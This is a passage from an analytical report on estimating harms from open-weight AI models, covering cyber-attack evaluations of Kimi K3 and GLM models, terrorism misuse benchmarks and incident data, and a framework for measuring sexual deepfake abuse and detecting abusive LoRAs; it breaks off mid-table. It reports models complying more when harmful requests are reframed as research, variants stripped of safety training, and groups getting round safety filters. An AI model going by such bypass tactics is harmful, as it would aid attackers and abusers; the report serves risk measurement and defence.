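Other estimates differ because they use different tests. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter lag is for individual tasks and the longer one is for simulated attacks on a network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a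 closed model from February on hacking but only one from December on general ability. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, so the private figure may be more accurate.

These lags are most relevant to a company considering publishing the weights of its best closed model. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the same amount, publishing the weights would make general abilities openly available about three months sooner, based on Raschka's figure, and hacking abilities six or seven months sooner, based on Epoch AI's. A closed developer may also have had a better private model for some time, and publishing that one could make abilities available even earlier.

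The lag would exaggerate the effect of a model like gpt-oss, which was not at the frontier. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, an existing open model already scored about as well, so the release made those abilities available little or no sooner. The clearest exception was finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss scored higher than all three open models. It is unknown how long another open model would have taken to catch up.

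A few months can still matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models with similar abilities arrive. Suppose an open model would cause 20 additional crimes a month until defenders finish this work, six months after the closed model appears, and 5 a month after that. If the open model arrives three months after the closed one instead of seven, it causes 65 more crimes, 60 before the defenders finish and 5 in the following month. If the defenders had already finished, releasing it four months earlier would add only 20.

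Like the reply about controlling only one release, this reasoning assumes that someone else will publish an equivalent model anyway. If a law or an agreement stopped every developer from doing so, it would prevent much more than a few months' worth of harm.

### Other developers' tests, and Kimi K3

To track the total effect of many releases, researchers need comparable tests from many developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, using four criteria designed for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. For most of the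 other 36 families, there is little suitable evidence for judging whether they are dangerous.

Governments can do some of the testing themselves. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

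The institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of the previous month, and 28.5 for the strongest American closed models. On a separate test of exploiting software flaws, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in that test's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

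Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. It also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But an attacker may need only one success, so that completion could matter more than the rise in the average from step 11 to step 17.

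The scores probably exaggerate the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it and gives it a way in. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the tests they could run, and they report no attempt to train it further for hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

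A later test came closer to real conditions because it used flaws in software that people actually use. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Researchers produced these attacks, and it is unknown how many criminals have done the same.

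## Terrorism cases and the problem of unseen local use

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 for hacking. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, argues that such tests treat terrorism as a secondary concern, so it built its own test. It published the first results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* on 1 July 2026, with a count of real cases in which AI had helped someone prepare for violence.

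### The pilot benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed. Two of the open models were variants whose makers had removed their safety training. Each test was a single question in English, with no attempt to bypass refusals. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Some questions stated an intent to cause harm, some gave a harmless purpose such as research, and some gave no purpose.

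The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content, so a count based on opening words would wrongly include these as refusals. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to research, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) compares the 42 per cent with the overall share of usable answers, which it gives as 32 per cent, instead of with the 17 per cent, which makes the effect of rewording look much smaller than it was.

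The two stripped variants complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, which raised the average for the whole sample. The other 25 models gave usable help about 27 per cent of the time, assuming that every model received the same number of prompts and that all the help the stripped variants gave was usable.

How much the stripping raises compliance depends on what an attacker would otherwise do. The average model complies 17 per cent of the time with someone who openly states a harmful purpose, so switching to a stripped variant adds almost 80 percentage points. For someone who claims to be a researcher, it adds just over 50 points, and less still if that person starts with a permissive model.

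Tech Against Terrorism found that, among models with their safety training intact, being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Anthropic's closed model Claude and the open model Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The test included only four closed models, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. The ranking also covers models as their developers released them, before any attempt to remove Falcon3's safety training.

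Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that 60 per cent of more than 130 AI systems failed a larger test in October. The pilot's "third" is a share of responses, while the 60 per cent is a share of systems, so the two figures do not show that models had become twice as helpful to terrorists since July. For example, if ten systems each gave harmful help in 30 per cent of their answers and the limit for passing was 25 per cent, all ten would fail.

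### Web search as the baseline

Tech Against Terrorism measured capability uplift by grading how far a model's answer went beyond what a competent person could find online in a comparable time. To establish that baseline, software ran web searches equivalent to the prompt and collected the results. This comparison is an improvement on earlier research on biological weapons, which Kapoor and colleagues had faulted for lacking one.

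Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. One answer is a low threshold, because a model that went beyond them in only 2 per cent of its answers would have a 45 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 30 answers.

A search baseline can show what a chatbot adds for someone who has no chatbot, but not what open weights add for someone who could use a closed service instead. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepted in an interview with DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argued that models change how quickly and easily people get it. That is plausible, but the benchmark only scores the answers and doesn't measure how long people take when using them.

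The benchmark also can't give a rate of attacks. Suppose 3,000 people a year ask a model for this kind of help, and 1,000 of them get a usable answer. If 10 of those attempt an attack, and 2 of the 10 couldn't have done so without the answer, the model adds two attempted attacks. If all 10 could have managed with a search engine or another chatbot, it adds none, but the benchmark score is the same.

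A lack of technical knowledge may not hold most attackers back, either. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots linked to extremism, online radicalisation or grievances. Firearms featured in 69 per cent of these incidents and explosives in 23 per cent. Help with researching targets or avoiding detection could matter in any of them, but detailed technical instructions would be relevant to far fewer.

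### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker covers more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are "linked to" more than 70 deaths. When the organisation announced these figures, it didn't say how many cases involved an open model or a modified variant, or what it meant by "linked to".

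The phrase could mean that the AI's help contributed to a death, or only that the killer had used AI beforehand. In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using ChatGPT to help write a manifesto. A manifesto doesn't make a stabbing easier to carry out. David Wells, writing for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says that the attacker also used AI to prepare, but he finds it difficult to determine AI's specific impact in this case or the others he lists.

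The 70 deaths are therefore at best a raw attribution, and a few attacks could account for most of the total. The deadliest attack in Zoschak and Keneally's data, in New Orleans, killed 14 people. An attack of that size would make up a fifth of the 70 deaths, so including or excluding one case can change the total considerably.

When published accounts of individual cases name a tool, it is usually ChatGPT. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke) describes an 18-year-old whom police arrested in Vienna in April 2025. His ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot.

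Other accounts are vaguer. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026, who police allege used "artificial intelligence" in possibly planning a school attack. None of these accounts identifies an open model running on a suspect's own computer. Some researchers suspect that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel used open models to help modify drones, but Broekaert and Clarke say more evidence is needed to establish this.

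The number of recorded cases is probably rising. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, report a notable increase in their database. But chatbot use also became far more common in the general population over the same period. If 50 people plot attacks each year and the share who consult a chatbot rises from 10 to 30 per cent, recorded cases can triple from 5 to 15 without any additional plots. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects something like this, with many more attacks involving AI but not necessarily more attacks overall.

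### How logs distort the comparison

A closed provider can alert the police to a suspicious conversation and hand over records under a court order. Court filings increasingly document suspects' chat logs, according to expert evidence to the British parliament quoted by DW. If someone runs an open model at home, no provider can alert the police or supply records. Investigators have to seize the computer, get past any encryption, and find a saved conversation or at least the model file. Closed services therefore leave more evidence of how a plotter used AI and are more likely to expose the plot.

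On a server where Broekaert and Clarke monitored Islamic State supporters, one user recommended locally run models because they don't send questions to companies that "may report you to the feds". Another said he had used one to write code. These messages are good evidence of interest in local models, but they don't show how many supporters use them or whether anyone has planned an attack with one.

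Differences in how often misuse is detected can reverse the apparent ranking of open and closed models. In a hypothetical year, 100 people plan attacks with help from AI.

| Tool | Actual cases | Share in which investigators identify the tool | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on own computer | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Closed service | 40 | 50% | 20 |

Open models account for 60 per cent of the cases but only 23 per cent of the records. An analyst who knew both detection rates could calculate the true numbers of cases by dividing 6 by 0.1 and 20 by 0.5, but nobody knows the real rates. If investigators actually identify 30 per cent of local cases, the six records represent only 20 cases, and closed services account for more. As with hotlines' counts of abuse imagery, analysts can't interpret the records without knowing how people searched.

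When there are no confirmed local cases, the total can't be estimated by scaling up the confirmed count. If investigators identified 10 per cent of local cases and there were 28, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none was on record. At a detection rate of 1 per cent, the same would be true of almost 300 cases. Both numbers are rough upper limits, not estimates of hidden cases. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the small number of documented plots to limited visibility rather than an absence of plots. Other plots may therefore exist, but limited visibility isn't evidence that there are many.

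The harm that unseen use can conceal is also limited. A completed terrorist attack usually becomes public whatever software the attacker used, whereas private image abuse may never come to light. Deaths from an attack are normally counted, even if nobody knows that a local model contributed to them.

Completed attacks are therefore better for comparing tools, because police learn of them without a provider's tip and have strong reason to search the attacker's devices. If local models were more common in completed attacks than in foiled plots, that would suggest providers' logs help to stop attacks. Investigators would need to record whether the suspect used a closed service, an open model hosted by someone else, or a local copy, and whether anyone had altered the model. They would also need to distinguish cases where they found no AI use from cases where they didn't look for it. Zoschak and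 Keneally already code each American incident by weapon, target and number of attackers, and could add the AI tool used where investigators disclose it.

Interviews do not depend on logs. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The tools they described were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but a member who used its chatbot was using the company's service, so a record that names an open model may not indicate local use.

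These interviews suggest that well-known hosted chatbots dominate not only because of how police find evidence. The group's commanders had reportedly learned to get round safety filters, which would make an uncensored model less necessary. But findings from one group in Nigeria may not apply to a teenager with a gaming computer in Europe, and former members can't describe what the group adopted after they left. Such studies are also slow. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that getting people to talk took a lot of trust-building.

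### General incident databases

Two general databases of AI incidents cover terrorism. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, and a separate research project runs the AI Incident Database. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* compared them in 2025. The AI Incident Database had collected reports on 1,140 incidents, while the OECD's mostly automated monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, enough to reach 1,140 in three and a half months. This difference shows how much such totals depend on the collection method.

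| | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Events that software classifies as causing harm, with a separate class for hazards | Publicly disclosed events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did |
| Main source | News articles, which software summarises | Mostly news reports that people submit and editors review |
| Duplicates | Groups articles, but one entry can cover many events | Groups reports of the same event under one incident |
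| Model used | No separate field | Names the alleged developer and deployer, which may not reveal a local or altered copy |

OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) is an entry dated 13 July, within days of Juelich's study. It records research on several groups and attacks as one incident, lists "Physical (death)" among the harms, and names no model. The attacks may also have their own entries, dated when they happened. Adding up deaths across entries could then count the same victims twice, and a chart by date would show a burst of incidents whenever researchers published.

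Monitors can also count audits as incidents. The OECD monitor, for example, classed AI Forensics' tests of Hugging Face's image editors as actual harm. If researchers tested 20 platforms next year and journalists covered each test, the monitor could log 20 more incidents without any change in abuse.

Better classification would help only where the reports contain enough detail. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, and compares eight models with expert reviewers. This may make the labels more consistent. But if a newspaper reports only that a suspect "used AI", neither software nor an expert can tell from the article which model it was.

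### Efficiency and private tools

Case counts can't show how much AI has changed terrorism, so much of the debate is about which technologies terrorists tend to adopt. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that AI makes some existing terrorist activities more efficient without transforming what terrorists can do. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and familiar tools. Attackers turned to knives and vehicles at a time when governments were worried about terrorist cyberattacks. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical and biological weapons research in the 1990s and early 2000s without demonstrating a serious operational capability, which suggests that practical skill was a bigger obstacle than information.

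One could reply that an uncensored model on a private computer fits this preference well. It costs nothing to download, people can adapt it, and no company sees what they ask. Glazzard and colleagues themselves suggest that fear of surveillance is one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI, and a local model largely removes that fear. Broekaert and Clarke add that local models much weaker than the best closed ones can still be good enough for many of the tasks terrorists care about.

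Such a model is less suitable in other respects. Someone has to set it up and own a computer that can run it, and cybercriminals who tried local models complained that they were slow and much less useful. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan gave its supporters advice on AI in 2025 that concentrated on cloud chatbots and favoured one that promised privacy. That advice is more than a year old, and local models have since become better and easier to install, so they may be becoming a more attractive option.

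Both sides could be right, because a tool can suit terrorists well and still lead to few additional attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A small effect would be hard to see in the totals. If AI had increased American plots and attacks by 5 per cent in 2025, it would account for about four of the 74 incidents. The total rose by 16 that year, and Zoschak and Keneally say a better system for finding incidents may explain some of the rise.

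Private tools could also increase the number of completed attacks without adding plotters. A lone attacker who gets advice from a local model has less need to contact a human planner, which would give the police a chance to intervene. Police and others disrupted 35 of the 74 American incidents, or 47 per cent. If greater secrecy had cut that share to 40 per cent, there would have been about 44 completed attacks instead of 39.

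## Building an estimate for sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a better subject for a numerical estimate than terrorism, because there are far more cases and researchers can already see some of the tools people use. A simple estimate needs three inputs:

marginal harm = N × f × (1 − s)

N is the number of abuses in a given period, f is the share that people committed using community variants, and s is the share of those that would have happened without the variants. N × f is the raw attribution, and multiplying it by 1 − s removes substitution.

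The value of s depends on what the estimate measures. If it measures what the fine-tuning community adds, s should include everyone who would otherwise have used an unmodified base model, a nudify app or a closed service. If it measures what open weights add as a whole, s will be lower because base models and the apps that run on them no longer count as alternatives.

### Which unknown matters most

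Suppose there are 1,000 abuses, f is between 0.3 and 0.7, and s is between 0.2 and 0.8. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, and give the following numbers of additional abuses.

| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.3 | 240 | 150 | 60 |
| f = 0.5 | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| f = 0.7 | 560 | 350 | 140 |

The estimate runs from 60 to 560, a ninefold range. It grows by a factor of 2.3 across the range of f and by a factor of 4 across the range of s, so uncertainty in s widens the range more. A study that narrowed f to between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave a range of 80 to 480, while one that narrowed s to the same interval would leave 120 to 420.

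Errors in s also matter more when s is high. If the true value is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimate halves, but if it is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the estimate falls by only an eighth.

The table holds N fixed, so it doesn't show another large uncertainty. The share of abuse that the community adds, which ranges from 6 to 56 per cent in the table, doesn't depend on N. But estimating the number of victims requires N, and if N is uncertain by a factor of ten, it matters more than the other two inputs.

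Researchers can also easily measure s for the wrong people. Suppose enthusiasts commit 200 of the 1,000 abuses, using variants for 90 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of those would have happened anyway. Casual users commit the other 800, using variants for 20 per cent, and 80 per cent of those would have happened anyway. The community then adds 126 abuses by enthusiasts and 32 by casual users, or 158 in total. Averaging s over all 1,000 abuses gives 0.7 and an estimate of only 102, because it gives too much weight to casual users, who committed most of their abuses without variants. The correct average covers only the 340 abuses committed with variants and is about 0.54.

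### Counting victims

Repeated surveys are the best way to measure N. Researchers ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims, so unlike the IWF's counts, the result doesn't depend on how hard anyone searches. A suitable question would be: "In the past 12 months, has anyone made or shared a fake or digitally altered sexual image or video of you without your consent?"

The 12-month limit is important because past victims would keep answering yes to a question about whether this has "ever" happened, so the results couldn't show a fall. "Digitally altered" includes Photoshop, but a question limited to AI would require victims to know how the image was made, which they often can't. Making and sharing should ideally be separate questions, since people are much more likely to find out about an image that someone has shared. Researchers also have to keep the wording the same each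 time, or a change in the answers may only reflect a change in the question.

Surveys need to be large because few people will report being victims. If 1 per cent of adults are victims in a year, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 100, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent, researchers would need about 43,000 people in each survey. Careless answers can also inflate the estimate. If 0.5 per cent of non-victims mistakenly tick "yes", a true rate of 1 per cent will look like 1.5 per cent.

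Even a perfect survey counts only victims who know that someone has made a deepfake of them. If the share who know rises from 20 to 30 per cent because websites start notifying people, the survey total will rise by half without any additional abuse. Researchers could ask victims how and when they found out, which would at least show whether notifications had become more common.

Victims rarely know which tool someone used, so these surveys provide little information about f or s. Researchers could also survey the public anonymously, asking whether people had made such an image, which tool they used, and what other tools were available to them. Many would not admit to making one, but even a rough split between apps, closed chatbots and downloaded models would help.

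### Finding the share made with variants

Estimates based on traces left in image files over-represent careless makers, who are less likely to remove the traces. The detector that Cui and colleagues used on forum images identified only the model family, such as Flux, not whether the maker had used a community variant.

New labelling rules may not help much with this estimate. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that from 2 December 2026 the EU requires providers of generative AI systems already on the market before August to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Newer systems get no grace period. An "AI-generated" mark doesn't identify the variant used, and someone running a model at home can leave it out. An estimate of f based on marked images would probably be too low.

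Seized computers provide more direct evidence, because police may find the model, the add-on and the images together. But police seize computers from a small and unusual group of people. Someone who used a website to make the images may have no model on their computer, so investigators would also need to check browsing and payment records before concluding that a suspect hadn't used AI.

Forum discussions cover many more people. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, examined 282,154 posts on an anonymous forum and 78,308 in six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. The paper covers the same dates and communities as *It Takes a Forum* but concentrates on what members share and request. The researchers labelled tools on the forum by keyword search, which worked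 well in a check of 200 posts.

| Mentions on the forum | Number |
|---|---|
| LoRA files | 13,834 |
| Models | 10,009 |
| Prompts | 6,209 |
| Commercial nudify products | 284 |

About 75 per cent of requests for resources were for tools that let people make images themselves, which is strong evidence that variants matter a great deal on this forum. LoRA files had 49 times as many mentions as commercial products, but this ratio can't be converted into an f of 0.98, because tools that are hard to use need more discussion than an app that works with one click. The researchers also never viewed the 119,418 images and videos attached to posts, so they couldn't tell which tools had made them.

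The forum also attracts a particular kind of user. On Reddit, 3,683 posts mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two-thirds of them included a referral link, which can earn the poster credits. If forum-style users make 90 per cent of their images with variants and app users make 5 per cent of theirs that way, f is 0.3 when forum-style users commit 29 per cent of all abuses and 0.7 when they commit 76 per cent. Researchers therefore need to know how much abuse each group commits, as well as which tools it uses.

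The victims may differ too. Medeiros and colleagues labelled 6,098 forum posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for people the requester knew. The victims in a survey of the general public would mostly be private individuals. Multiplying the survey's N by this forum's f would therefore combine mostly private victims with the tools people use mostly against celebrities.

### Recognising abusive models from their weights

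Another way to study the community is to count the variants built for abuse, but their names and tags are unreliable. The usual test is to run a model and look at its output, but investigators often can't do that with models built for child sexual abuse material. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says criminal liability for creating such images had prevented developers from testing their models, and announces powers to allow such testing. In 2026, two teams published ways to classify a LoRA without generating any images.

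In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary, adult and child-abuse LoRAs without generating pictures. They load a LoRA into its base image model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. They run the model for 30 steps with no prompt, record the activity in some of its internal layers, and average these records over many samples of noise. They then train a simple classifier on the averages to tell the three kinds of LoRA apart.

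The team tested this on real child-abuse LoRAs, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them, and on roughly 1,000 ordinary and adult LoRAs from Civitai. The last column below gives the lowest detection rate statistically consistent with catching every one.

| Base model | Child-abuse LoRAs tested | Caught | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
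| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | 90% |
| Flux | 74 | 74 | 4.2% | 95% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the adult LoRAs. Some of these flags may be correct, because the LoRAs' makers could have trained them on abuse images. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the groups can be separated in these data, but they do not promise near-perfect detection on a working site.

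The second method doesn't run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, start from the correction that a LoRA adds to each grid of numbers in the base model. In an idealised case, the correction is a product of three things:

correction = strength × what the LoRA adds × the cue that triggers it

Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, can recover the middle part. The researchers take this main direction from each of several layers, join the directions into one list of numbers and give it to a classifier. In the idealised case, changing the LoRA's strength or its trigger word leaves the direction unchanged.

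Africa and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used only harmless LoRAs. They trained 300 on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, as a legal stand-in for one feature of abusive models. The method scored 0.993 for telling the age groups apart. This score is roughly the probability that the method ranks a LoRA from the right group above one from another group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers hid the age behind a trigger word, the score fell to 0.83 overall but was still 0.96 for children.

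They also applied the age classifier to 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, and it confidently misclassified none. The true error rate on such subjects could still be about 0.5 per cent. A harder test would use innocent LoRAs of children, such as one made for a picture book. An age detector should flag those, so a hub would also need a way to recognise sexual content. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that methods that work on harmless stand-ins may not work on abusive models.

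Small error rates become a serious problem when abusive models are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 LoRAs, of which 100 were built for child abuse, and a detector catches all 100.

| False-positive rate | Innocent LoRAs flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged LoRAs that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1% | 999 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 4% | 3,996 | 4,096 | 2% |

At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the count is 11 times too high. The count would also rise whenever the hub grew, even if nobody uploaded another abusive model. Researchers can subtract the expected false positives, but they need to know the rate very precisely. If they assume a rate of 1 per cent when it is really 1.1 per cent, they will estimate about 200 abusive models instead of 100.

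Combining detectors could help. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent LoRAs and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 10 of the 99,900 would be flagged by both. In practice, both will probably wrongly flag the same unusual LoRAs. But Africa and colleagues found that combining their method with noise testing distinguished harmless subjects better than either method alone, so the mistakes overlap only partly.

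Neither team tested for LoRAs that depict real adults without consent, the category that matters most for sexual deepfakes. The weights might show that a LoRA depicts a particular woman, but not whether she agreed to it. Estimating f from a count of abusive LoRAs would also require data on how often people use each one.

### Whether the abuse would have happened anyway

Researchers can estimate s when access to variants suddenly changes. Suppose people make 200 deepfakes a week with a group of variants, and a hub then removes those files. Researchers compare the change with an unaffected series, as in the proposed study of Civitai's ban, and conclude that the removal prevented 40 deepfakes a week. If the other 160 would have happened anyway, s is 0.8.

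But some users will have saved copies. If they made 120 of the 200 deepfakes, only the people who made the other 80 lost access. Half of those 80 disappeared, so s is 0.5 for that group. With 1,000 abuses and f at 0.5, this correction raises the marginal effect from 100 to 250. The correction assumes that people who saved copies would have found alternatives as readily as people who didn't. They may have saved copies because they had no good alternative, in which case s would be even lower.

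A dip in the use of variants during the Grok surge would also help researchers estimate s, though only for the services available at the time. Grok accounted for 12.9 per cent of model mentions on the anonymous forum, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, so even people who favour local tools evidently consider closed ones.

Mentions of tools on the forum rose briefly in July and August 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban in May may have displaced sharing onto the forum. Their data start on 9 June, so they can't compare this rise with the level before the ban. A rival hub also restricted celebrity and pornographic models in July, which fits the timing better. Members could also have mentioned tools more often without making more images.

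The same study suggests how a community might lower s by teaching people. Of 172 named users who posted generated content, 71 had first taken part in other ways, and 40 of those had already interacted with members who gave instructions or shared tools. Some of the 40 might never have made an image without that help. But active members interact with many users, so some of this contact would be likely even if the instruction had no effect. Over 95 per cent of posts were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow the users who made them.

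### What the formula leaves out

Apps that run on community variants belong in the estimate, but their users may not know which model they are using. If researchers can measure only direct use, they need a second term:

marginal harm = N × [f × (1 − s) + a × (1 − t)]

Here f covers direct use, a is the share of abuses that people commit through apps running on variants, and t is the share of those that would have happened anyway. Suppose N is 1,000, f is 0.3 and s is 0.5, which gives 150 additional abuses. If a is 0.4 and t is 0.7, the apps add another 120, so an estimate that left them out would miss almost half of the 270 additional abuses. The value of t could be high, because some app makers could have used a base model or trained their own.

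The formula also misses abuse by people who discover deepfakes through the community but then use an unrelated app. This abuse doesn't count towards f or a, even though it wouldn't have happened without the community. Only a comparison of total abuse with and without the community would include it.

The basic formula also leaves out severity. Suppose people use variants to make 100 explicit videos, and without variants they would have made only 60 milder pictures. The formula counts 40 additional abuses but not the greater severity of the other 60. If a video counts as three times as harmful as a mild picture, the increase is 300 − 60 = 240 units of harm, compared with 120 for the 40 additional videos alone. People will disagree about such weights, so researchers should also publish separate totals for each type of image.

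The estimate should also count victims and images separately. If 100 victims with 4 images each become 110 victims with 9 images each, the number of victims rises by 10 per cent and the number of images by almost 150 per cent. Variants trained on one person could plausibly have this effect, because making another picture of her takes little work.

Finally, an estimate of net harm should subtract the abuse that open models help prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that open weights allow more independent research. For example, both methods for recognising abusive LoRAs required access to the base models' internals. Open models can also classify sensitive images on a private machine, whereas GPT-4.1 would not process the most explicit images in the study of Civitai's paid requests.

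Most of these benefits come from base models, so they count in favour of open weights but not necessarily of the fine-tuning community. A detector for abusive variants, however, prevents harm that comes from the fine-tuning community itself. That prevented harm need not be subtracted separately if N already leaves it out, as a count from a victim survey would.

### Legal changes that could serve as tests

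New laws could change access enough to reveal s, if they affect the right tools and people obey them.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudify tools | AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| UK offence on child sexual abuse image-generators | Making or adapting such a tool, among other acts | Passed, but not in force in late August 2026 |
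| UK offence on "purported intimate image generators" | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudify tool | Police guidance published in October 2026, without a start date |

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms when the EU ban starts. Jarovsky quotes the ban as covering "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of nudification systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that general systems also need adequate safeguards. The ban therefore affects closed services, apps and open models together, so a fall in abuse wouldn't show how much came from community variants.

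The ban may not have changed access much so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable in the EU. A study that treated 2 December as the day people lost access might find no effect because they still had it.

Other changes began on the same day. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps off their platforms. If app stores respond by removing apps worldwide, countries outside the EU will be a poor comparison. The labelling deadline could also make more images identifiable as AI-generated, so a count of labelled images might rise even if abuse fell.

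The British offence on child-abuse image-generators would be a closer test of the fine-tuning community, because it applies to people who make or adapt the tools. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) covers England and Wales, and in late August the official text marked it "Prospective", meaning not yet in force. Scotland has a parallel offence, which would allow a comparison if the two took effect on different dates, though people can easily share files across the border, which would weaken the comparison.

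The start date of the other British offence is less clear. The official text of *Purported intimate image generators* makes it a crime to make or supply these tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on the new offences but doesn't give their start date. Researchers should confirm the date before using Britain as a test or as an unaffected comparison for the EU.

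### A study planned in advance

Researchers who choose their dates and comparisons after seeing the results can nearly always find some effect, so they should publish a plan first. A plan for the EU ban could look like this.

| Choice | What the researchers commit to |
|---|---|
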